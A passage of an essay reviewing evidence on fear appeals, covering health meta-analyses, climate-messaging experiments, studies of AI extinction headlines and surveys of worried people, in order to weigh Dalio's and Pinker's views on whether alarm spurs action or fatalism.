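Witte and Allen, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), pooled the existing experiments and concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones, but increase both useful action and defensiveness. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message seemed to change behaviour most, while strong fear with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensiveness, as Witte's model predicts. But Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, note that the final analysis used a standard statistical test instead of the version meant for meta-analysis. It also counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either self-efficacy or response-efficacy information, so it couldn't show which kind mattered.

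Tannenbaum and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 127 papers, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each sample, they compared the group that saw the most frightening message with a group that saw a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. They combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35.

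The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 puts the average person in the frightened group above about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. If 50 people in 100 would book a medical test without the message, an effect of this size would raise the number to about 61. If only 10 would have booked, it would rise to about 16. This is a worthwhile gain from a leaflet, but most people would do the same thing with or without the message.

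Some kinds of message did better than others:

| | Average d | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Message says that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | Yes: 0.43 | No: 0.21 |
| Recommended action | Once: 0.43 | Repeatedly: 0.21 |
| Message stresses severity and personal risk | Both: 0.39 | Neither: 0.12 |

Fear appeals also worked slightly better on audiences with more women. These comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves because they are not randomized. Studies that recommended a vaccination may differ in other ways from studies that recommended a lifetime of exercise, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

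Messages that stressed severity without personal risk improved attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so they may have had no effect on what people did. When messages stressed both, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63. Dalio's advice to think about "the unacceptably bad scenario" concerns severity, and these results suggest that people also need to believe the scenario could happen to them.

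Janis's idea that too much fear backfires found little support. Only 21 samples allowed a comparison of high with moderate fear, and the average difference was almost zero (d = −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that extra fear stops helping beyond a certain point but does no harm. The confidence interval is wide, though, from −0.34 to 0.24, and the individual results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06. Extra fear could therefore reduce a message's effect by more than the average benefit of a fear appeal, or increase it by nearly as much.

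Comparing different people may also be the wrong way to look for such a limit. Bigsby and Albarracín report that researchers who measured fear repeatedly in the same person did find a curved relationship. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) describes one of these studies, in which James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found that fear rising and then falling predicted whether people checked if they had been vaccinated against meningitis. This pattern resembles Dalio's advice to worry, take precautions and then calm down.

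### Telling people that the remedy works

Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the two kinds of efficacy. They pooled 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, excluding attitudes, with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when the message said the remedy worked, and 0.18 without that statement. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made almost no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

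In 19 comparisons, everybody received a frightening message and the researchers varied only what it said about how well the remedy worked or how hard it was to carry out. Encouraging information raised intentions or behaviour by 0.79, more than twice the average effect of the fear itself. Part of that gap may arise because some people in the comparison groups had read that the remedy was ineffective or difficult. Messages that were encouraging on both points (0.81) did about as well as messages that only said the remedy worked (0.73).

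The evidence is too thin to conclude that self-efficacy doesn't matter. Only one of the 84 papers in the analysis varied it separately from response efficacy, a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for that experiment are erratic, and each comes from only 40 people. The fear appeal had its largest effect, 1.42, on people who received no efficacy information, the opposite of what Witte would expect. A larger experiment by Wong and Cappella in 2009, with more than 500 smokers, fits her model almost perfectly. Fear had no effect on the smokers' intention to quit when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81).

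### The dispute over six studies

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (*Threatening communication*, 2013) thought that earlier meta-analyses had included too many experiments that could not test the theory. They kept only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that each combination of the two went to a different group of people. In the six studies that qualified, they found a clear interaction, in which threat changed people's behaviour only when efficacy was high.

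In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues went further and attacked what they called "the false belief in fear appeals". According to Moussaoui and colleagues, critics of fear appeals argue that health campaigns use them because of an intuition that scaring people will make them change, but that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. Several groups replied, and Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of the larger recent meta-analyses, co-wrote one of the replies.

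Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the 2013 paper as an example of negative effects, while Bigsby and Albarracín cite it for a null result, an overall effect on behaviour of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.22. Those figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.07 to 0.29. The upper end reaches the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, so the two sets of numbers barely conflict.

Much of the disagreement is about which experiments to include. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked whether frightening messages persuade people more than weaker ones on average, so they could use hundreds of samples and treat a change of attitude as a success. Peters and colleagues asked whether fear changes the behaviour of people who doubt that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. Very few experiments can test this, because they have to measure behaviour. A smoker who now disapproves more strongly of smoking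 but still smokes would not be a success.

They also interpret messages without an efficacy statement differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that even these messages had a positive effect, 0.21, and took this as evidence that they do not backfire. But a message can leave out efficacy without making the reader feel helpless. Students, for example, already know that they can wear a seat belt. Kok and his colleagues worry about people who have repeatedly tried to give up smoking, and experiments on students provide little evidence of how those people would respond to a message with no efficacy statement.

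Bigsby and Albarracín's figures for discouraging messages are a better test. When researchers told people that the remedy did not work well, fear appeals still had an average effect of 0.23. When they told people that it was hard to carry out, the average was 0.09, which could be zero. Neither result shows a backfire, but they come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, respectively. Averages also don't rule out harm to a minority, because the average still improves if a message sends ten more people to the doctor and persuades two others never to go.

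It is also unclear how much harm defensive reactions do. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and other chronic diseases. One version contained only threats, and the other two added advice on coping, either before or after the threats. Results did not differ significantly between versions on any measure, including intentions to change. With groups this small, the study would probably have missed an effect size of 0.29, so it does not show that the advice was useless. But people who felt more able to protect themselves reported more denial, although they were also less likely to push the subject out of their minds. Moussaoui and colleagues also cite a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who reacted more strongly against the warnings were slightly more likely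 to try to quit.

Both sides agree that frightening messages should come with information about how to cope, but they disagree about how much harm or good the fear does without that information.

### Who went for the injection?

Limbu and Huhmann reviewed 54 articles on fear appeals and vaccination, most of them about COVID-19. Of the 38 that measured intentions, 18 found that fear significantly increased people's intention to get vaccinated, and four found a negligible effect or a decrease. Fear increased intentions in almost nine in ten of the relevant Chinese studies but only a third of the American ones.

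Remarkably, only one of the 54 studies measured whether people got vaccinated. Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many took the vaccine. Leventhal's Yale seniors had responded to fear about the same disease decades earlier, and one null result does not refute that finding.

The review is weaker evidence against fear appeals than it may look. It counts significant results, so it records a small effect as no effect when a study was too small to detect it. Also, 32 of the articles drew on theories of framing, and framing studies typically compare a warning about staying unvaccinated with a promise of good health from the vaccine. Such a comparison can show no difference even if the warning works better than no message at all.

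Still, intentions predict behaviour poorly. Limbu and Huhmann cite meta-analyses in which intentions account for only 28% of the variation in what people do. Someone may intend to get a vaccine but find a long queue, or lose interest after a foreign trip is cancelled. Limbu and Huhmann also expect fear to weaken between the message and the appointment. The experiments rarely test this. In about four fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message.

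### From personal dangers to existential risk

On average, these experiments give Dalio modest support and count against the idea that alarm usually makes people give up. They are least informative about the message Pinker fears most, that disaster is coming and nothing will stop it. The best test of his claim about paralysis would be to lower people's sense of efficacy, but Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that few researchers have tried this because it seems unethical.

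The experiments also relied heavily on students, whereas warnings about existential risk are aimed at the public. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, with an average effect of 0.34, compared with 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose both the danger and the remedy. Participants did not have to work out which danger deserved attention, or choose between a vaccine and a useless herbal tonic. A frightened public deciding what to do about a rival country's missiles has to make that kind of choice. The experiments can show whether fear makes people more likely to follow advice, but not whether it leads them to good advice. They also test the effect of a single message or a short course, not of worry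 that lasts for years. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples came from studies that measured fear at all, so in the rest, the information or some other emotion may have caused the effect.

The remedies differ even more, because a person can get vaccinated but cannot remove a shared danger alone. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, telling people that an action works helped, but telling them that it is easy added little. A campaigner against nuclear war can truthfully say that writing to a politician is easy, but cannot honestly promise that a letter will prevent a war.

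Environmental messages are closer to warnings about existential risk than most of the other topics in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, and they had the smallest average effect of the ten, 0.06, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. The two analyses used different sets of studies, so the gap is only weak evidence that fear about shared dangers changes people's opinions more than their plans or actions.

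## Experiments with messages about climate change and AI

Researchers who study how to talk about climate change disagree in much the same way as Dalio and Pinker. According to *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025), some scholars warn that frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others think people become complacent when they lose sight of the threat.

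In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions that behavioural scientists had proposed to encourage action on the climate. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One intervention was a text in the "doom and gloom" style, accompanied by pictures. It said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who mainly feared for polar bears and glaciers was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated how hopeful, anxious, scared or helpless they felt about climate change before and after viewing the material.

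All participants then rated four beliefs, such as that climate change is a global emergency, and nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a dull task to get trees planted. Each page contained 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

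The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated a 94% chance that the true figure was between 9.8% and 14.6%. The text changed opinions much less. The best interventions raised belief by only 2.3% and policy support by 2.6%, and the gloomy text was not the best at either. Compared with the control group, it also reduced the number of trees people planted, and no intervention increased it.

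### Why people shared more and planted less

Agreeing to share a tip takes a second, while searching eight pages of numbers takes minutes. Someone who has just read an alarming text may want to do something about it but not want to search through the numbers.

Time may explain much of the fall in tree planting. The control group had to spend only ten seconds reading Dickens, whereas an intervention could last about five minutes. Participants expected the whole study to take fifteen minutes, so those who spent longer on an intervention may have had less time left to plant trees. The interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five other interventions, not including the gloomy text, now appeared to increase planting. The adjustment is only suggestive, because participants chose how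 long to spend, and conscientious people may both read more slowly and plant more trees.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that dark messages may have made planting a tree seem futile against so large a problem, which would be a small case of the paralysis that Pinker fears. But two of the four interventions that most clearly reduced planting were not gloomy. In one, people read a flier inviting them to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions, then answered fifteen questions about it. In the other, they wrote a letter for a child to read in about 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. Either exercise seems unlikely to make people despair, but both took time. The fall in planting is therefore weak evidence of paralysis, although the gloomy text could have discouraged people as well as delaying them.

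Another possibility is that people who had agreed to share the tip felt they had already done enough. But Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people who were willing to share also planted more trees, both in the control group and after every intervention. This counts somewhat against the idea, but the sharers may have been more motivated from the start, so the pattern doesn't show how sharing affected any one person's willingness to plant.

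### People who doubt the danger

The effects varied with participants' initial belief in climate change, which averaged about 86 on a scale of 0 to 100. Among those who started below about 65, the gloomy text reduced support for climate policies, though it still made them more willing to share the tip.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the answers of 51,224 people in 60 countries. It divided each country's participants at the midpoint into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The gloomy text did not significantly raise belief or policy support in either half, and it reduced conservatives' policy support. The effect on conservatives was about 1.7 points worse than the effect on liberals on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.15 to 3.33), a small difference that may be close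 to zero. Both halves planted fewer trees after reading the text.

Earlier experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest why alarming messages might make some people less concerned. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, a dire message threatens people's belief that the world is safe, stable and fair, and those who believe this most strongly may discount the evidence. In effect, the message makes them more complacent rather than paralysing them.

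The control group's results challenge Dalio's first assumption, that worry leads to action, in a different way. Conservatives in that group believed in climate change less than liberals did (74.2 against 80.7) but planted just as many trees (5.09 against 5.02). Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that some conservatives may have wanted to protect nature for its own sake, or preferred planting trees to government action. Belief still predicted planting within both political groups, but less strongly among conservatives.

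After the interventions, conservatives and liberals diverged. Eight of the eleven interventions reduced tree planting among conservatives, compared with four among liberals, and the differences remained after allowing for the time people had spent. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues think that conservatives may do less for the environment when the work is presented as a solution to climate change. If so, a campaigner who wants people to plant trees might do better to talk about forests than about climate change.

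### A task that takes the same time either way

The same gloomy text had a more favourable result in a second experiment. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) studied 3,055 people in six countries who had just completed the larger study's survey and tree task.

Participants first clicked on boxes as fast as they could for ten seconds, which let the researchers adjust the difficulty to each person. They then made 24 choices between resting for ten seconds to earn 3 credits for a charity and clicking for ten seconds at between 50% and 95% of their top speed to earn 4, 12 or 20 credits. Half of the choices benefited a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and the other half one that provides food to prevent starvation.

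The control group was more willing to work for the food charity than for the climate charity, but people who had read the gloomy text showed no such preference. Compared with the control group, their choices shifted about 3% towards the climate charity, relative to the food charity. Two other interventions had similar effects. One described recent disasters in the participant's own region, and the other presented climate action as a patriotic way to protect the national way of life.

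The design of the clicking task probably explains part of the difference from the tree task. Resting took exactly as long as working, so nobody could finish sooner by refusing to help. The clicking task also left more room for improvement, since only 27% of these participants reached the maximum, compared with 61% in the tree task.

The people in the two analyses also differed. The six countries were all European or English-speaking. Of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, Cutler and colleagues kept only about half, removing those who misunderstood the instructions twice or missed more than a fifth of the choices. They found evidence that leaving out inattentive people might explain why their results were more positive. Such exclusions reduce noise, but these came after people had read the messages. If the gloomy text left some readers too dispirited to concentrate, the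 analysis would have excluded the people Pinker worries about.

The comparison with food makes it harder still to tell whether alarm increases effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control group works in 73% of the choices for food and 70% of those for the climate. A message could close the gap by raising the climate figure to 73% or by lowering the food figure to 70%. In the second case, the message would reduce effort to help hungry people without increasing effort for the climate, which would fit Pinker's claim that people's capacity for anxiety is limited. Cutler and colleagues recommend that future studies measure people's choices before and after a message, which would help show which of these happened.

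The result for the gloomy text is also statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.036, and the researchers compared eleven interventions with the control group, accepting any p-value below 0.05. If no intervention worked and the tests were independent, they would still have had about a 43% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They also used a mathematical model to estimate how much effort reduced a reward's value to each person, which separates motivation from erratic choices. The gloomy text had no reliable effect on that measure. Cutler and colleagues base their conclusions on the two interventions that succeeded on both measures, one about local disasters and one about patriotism.

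### Good news about emissions

*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested reassurance as an alternative to frightening people, which can discourage them. It used the real news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. Some commentators thought the public was tired of gloom and that a story of progress would motivate people by making the problem look solvable.

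Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. They also didn't feel the greater sense of efficacy that advocates of optimistic messages had predicted. In an earlier survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding had found that negative emotions were much more strongly correlated with motivation and a feeling of efficacy than hope was.

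This is direct evidence for the mechanism behind Dalio's maxim, that people who feel safe do less. However, the experiment compared good news with bad news, so the difference may be partly due to bad news raising motivation. Each message also had only about 144 readers, and people's stated motivation can be very different from what they do.

One intervention in the 63-country study gave people examples of successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer and protests in the American Midwest that pushed five governors to build a network of electric car chargers. It also stressed that there was still time to make a difference. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that it increased belief in climate change and support for climate policies among both liberals and conservatives, although conservatives planted fewer trees after it.

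Hornsey and Fielding's participants learned that the problem had stopped getting worse, which is a reason to relax, whereas the other participants learned that people like them had forced governments to act and could do it again. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it may help with the preparedness paradox. A government could report that emissions have stopped growing and credit the policies responsible, so that voters see the success as a reason to keep those policies.

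### Headlines about extinction

Critics of AI warnings often worry more about distraction than about despair. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and as unconstructive.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI draws people's concern away from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

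Participants in one group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or politics. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing each of several catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

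The extinction headlines made people take the catastrophic risks more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise of 0.31 was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

If the headlines had distracted people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly it rose or stayed about the same:

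| Rating of immediate harms (scale) | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction. The one sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the third. The figures for the third experiment imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so if the headlines make present harms seem less important, the effect is probably small. Participants in the third experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as much more likely than catastrophic ones and rated AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms.

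This is good evidence against one version of Pinker's finite budget, in which reading about one danger immediately lowers concern about another. But a person filling in rating scales can give bias, job losses and extinction nine points each, while somebody with £20 to donate or a single vote to cast has to put one problem ahead of another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank AI's effects, sign a petition and say whether they supported AI policies, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings.

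Institutions often have to make such choices. A ministry with money for one new team must choose between studying biased hiring software and studying AI systems that might escape human control, even if all its officials worry about both. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider it an open question whether talk of existential risk shifts funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas.

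Showing that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms would take a different sort of evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one common version of this charge, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from those harms. Both steps need support. Hype and talk of extinction did grow together, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused the hype, and the fears could have followed. And more investment in AI would not necessarily leave fewer people working on its present harms.

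### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a much more alarming message than five headlines. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

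*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered identical surveys before and after the event. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 gave a higher probability and six a lower one.

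Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend.

Before the event, 93% of the 89 people agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This mildly supports Dalio's side, since people who thought humanity was doomed would have little reason to make mitigation a priority. But nobody asked the audience whether they felt hopeless or intended to do anything, and people can call a problem a priority even if they have privately given up on it.

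The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll, and Soares helped to write up the results. The audience was also unusual, having chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. In a 2023 American poll, 70% of voters agreed with the statement about global priority, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results may be a poor guide to how people would react if they hadn't sought out a warning.

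That gap is significant, given what happened among climate sceptics. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI catastrophe as less likely than its immediate harms, so a large part of the public may already doubt the risk of catastrophe. If these people respond to extinction warnings as climate sceptics did to the gloomy text, a frightening campaign could win over people already inclined to agree and lose some support among the rest. The AI experiments don't show that this happens, but an average shift in concern could hide it.

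### From concern to support for rules

The evidence linking concern about AI to support for regulation comes largely from surveys. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links support for legal rules to trust, perceived risk and, especially, whether people think the European Union's existing measures go far enough. People who took more interest in AI knew more about those measures, but that did not directly make them more supportive. In the United States, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses 2023 national survey data to examine how perceived risk and trust relate to support for softer and stronger forms of AI governance.

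Surveys alone cannot show whether warnings create this support, because people who distrust large technology companies may both favour regulating them and readily believe that their products are dangerous. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read an article about extinction, an article about present harms or neither, then giving everyone a small sum of money to keep or donate to a group campaigning for regulation. Ideally, they would also vary whether the article described a workable remedy, as some of the health experiments did.

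### Brief messages and small costs

Like most of the health experiments, these tested brief warnings and measured their effects almost immediately. An experiment that ends within an hour cannot show whether repeated warnings would gradually persuade people or numb them.

Most of the effects were also small. Cutler and colleagues point out that small changes in the everyday behaviour of millions of people can make a sizeable difference. That is true of emissions, because every tonne avoided reduces warming, but it is less clearly true of a treaty, where a 3% rise in support makes no difference unless it is enough to get the treaty signed.

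Only the tree task and the clicking task required participants to give up anything for the cause, namely a few minutes of their time. Both were private actions with a guaranteed result, since the researchers promised a tree for each page and a donation for each successful burst of clicking. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to advocacy or voting, which are closer to what preventing a shared danger requires.

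Even experts find it hard to guess how a message will affect what people do. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the public did. Neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting.

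## Surveys of worried people and what they do

Dalio and Pinker are arguing about worry over real dangers, which builds up over years. Researchers can't produce that kind of worry in an hour, but they can survey people who already feel it and ask what they do about it. Without random assignment, though, any difference between worried and calm people may have some other cause.

### The survey behind Pinker's charge of fatalism

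Pinker claims that talk of doom makes people give up, and he supports this with one sentence about a survey. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports the survey, which covered 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. They came from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years, and how likely it was that humans would be wiped out.

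Among respondents, 54% put the chance of our way of life ending at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance of humanity being wiped out that high. The average answers corresponded to probabilities of 47% and 25%. Randle and Eckersley doubt that respondents thought these estimates through, and think the answers more likely express a general fear about the future.

Participants then read six statements about how to respond. Two expressed what Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, two fundamentalism and two activism. People could agree with as many as they liked. The table gives the percentage who agreed, first for everyone and then grouped by how likely they thought each outcome was.

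| Statement, in brief | Everyone | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and our loved ones | 48 | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 36 | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
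| Return to traditional religious teachings | 35 | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| Transform our worldview and way of life | 78 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a movement for a fairer, sustainable world | 68 | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

The majority Pinker mentions is the 52% in the first row. He reports it correctly, if an even chance counts as "probably". But he doesn't mention that 42% of the less pessimistic people agreed with the same statement, or that 79% of the pessimists also agreed that we need to transform our way of life.

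Many people must have agreed with both statements. Among those who gave our way of life at least an even chance of ending, 52% endorsed looking after their own and 79% endorsed transformation. These add up to 131%, so at least 31% endorsed both. That is about three fifths of the people Pinker presents as fatalists, and the overlap could be much larger. In the whole sample, fewer than 6% disagreed that we need to transform our way of life. Even if all of them endorsed looking after their own, they would make up only about an eighth of the people who endorsed it.

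Someone could reasonably agree with both. A father can store food for his children and vote for a carbon tax. Looking after one's family when the future seems grim is also close to what Dalio recommends, so agreeing with it need not mean giving up. Pinker's "Eat, drink and be merry" fits the second statement better, and people who expected our way of life to end were no more likely than others to agree with that statement.

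The figures for extinction fit Pinker's view better. People who gave extinction at least an even chance were 16 points more likely to endorse looking after their own and 6 points more likely to say that we should enjoy life and not worry. They were also twice as likely to believe in a final conflict between good and evil. But they were no more likely than anyone else to agree that we should change our way of life. If expecting a disaster made people want to prevent it, as Dalio's principle implies, they should have been more likely to agree. However, almost four in five people agreed with the statement whatever they expected, which may have left little room for a difference.

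Some of the wording makes the results harder to interpret. The first statement includes the claim that the future looks grim, so an optimist has a reason to reject it even if he cares only about his family. That alone would make pessimists more likely than optimists to agree. Someone who looks forward to people giving up cars and meat might also count that as the end of our existing way of life.

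Randle and Eckersley also asked only for opinions. People can agree that the world must change without doing anything about it, and the survey cannot show which of them had joined a campaign or insulated a house.

### Torres's criticism

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, by the existential risk writer Phil Torres (who now publishes as Émile P. Torres), disputes the argument that this survey is meant to support. Torres begins with a line that Pinker quotes just before the survey, from Kai Bird's *New York Times* review of a book about nuclear weapons. Bird wrote that the grim facts should convince any reasonable person that "humanity is screwed." According to Torres, Bird meant that somebody would probably use such a weapon again, not that humanity was about to die out.

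More importantly, Torres distinguishes a warning from a declaration that all hope is lost. The astrophysicist Martin Rees wrote that civilisation might have no better than even odds of surviving the century unless it changed course. Torres compares him to a doctor who tells a patient that he has a 50% chance of dying if he doesn't change his habits, not that he will die whatever he does.

Likewise, a survey respondent who gave humanity an even chance of survival might have thought that the outcome depended on what people did next. Randle and Eckersley asked how likely the end was, but not whether anybody could prevent it, so the answers don't show which respondents were fatalists.

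Pinker replied to a later article by Torres in an email that Why Evolution Is True published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He said he had used the quotation as an apt phrase to introduce "fatalism and its dangers", without claiming that the *Times* writer agreed with him. That is a fair defence of the quotation, but it means the quotation is not evidence that anyone has become fatalistic. The claim then rests almost entirely on the survey, which is too weak to support it alone.

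Torres's defence of the experts also has a gap. Researchers' books may be carefully conditional, while a member of the public who sees a headline remembers only the 50% figure. Torres accepts that how one warns the public matters. If people take a conditional warning to mean certain disaster, it could still paralyse them, whatever its author intended.

### Worry, fear and helplessness about the climate

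Studies of climate change come closer to testing this, because some ask about helplessness directly. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (Smith and Leiserowitz, 2013) used a survey of 1,001 American adults from the winter of 2009–10. Participants rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions when they thought about global warming. Half felt at least moderately worried, 46% hopeful, 45% helpless and 36% afraid. They also rated their support for nine policies on a scale from 1 to 4.

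Smith and Leiserowitz then used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each emotion goes with policy support among people who are alike on the other measures. Worry was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.49. A person one standard deviation more worried than an otherwise similar person would typically be about half a standard deviation more supportive, or roughly a third of a point on the four-point scale. Hope came next at 0.19, followed by interest at 0.12. The coefficients for fear (−0.03) and helplessness (−0.02) were close to zero.

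The coefficient for worry fell to 0.25 when the analysis also controlled for people's values, politics and other characteristics. It was still the largest in the analysis, ahead of egalitarian values at 0.18. Party and political ideology, which had predicted support well before emotions and values were included, no longer added much.

Worry and fear had a correlation of 0.67, so people who felt one usually felt the other. Fear's near-zero coefficient means that, among equally worried people, those who were also afraid supported the policies no more than those who weren't. Frightened people as a group may still have been more supportive than calm people, because most of them were worried too. The analysis therefore doesn't quite show that worry helps and fear does nothing.

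People who felt helpless did not support climate policies noticeably less than others who were equally worried. This counts against Pinker, because if helplessness made people stop caring what governments did, it should have lowered their support. Helpless people were also somewhat more likely than others to feel hopeful (the correlation was 0.43), perhaps because someone can feel unable to do anything about global warming personally and still hope that governments will. Some people may also give high ratings to every emotion on a list.

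Supporting a policy in a survey is easy, though, and support was lower for a policy with an obvious price. 85% of participants favoured more research into renewable energy and 61% favoured a treaty to cut emissions by 90%, but only 34% accepted an extra 25 cents of tax on a gallon of petrol.

*When worry about climate change leads to climate action* (Bouman et al., 2020) reports a similar link in Europe, based on answers from about 44,000 people in 23 countries. People who worried more about climate change tended to feel more personally responsible for reducing it, and those who felt responsible were more likely to save energy and support climate policies. This suggests that worry may lead people to act by making them think the problem is partly theirs, with fright playing little part.

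### When worry disrupts daily life

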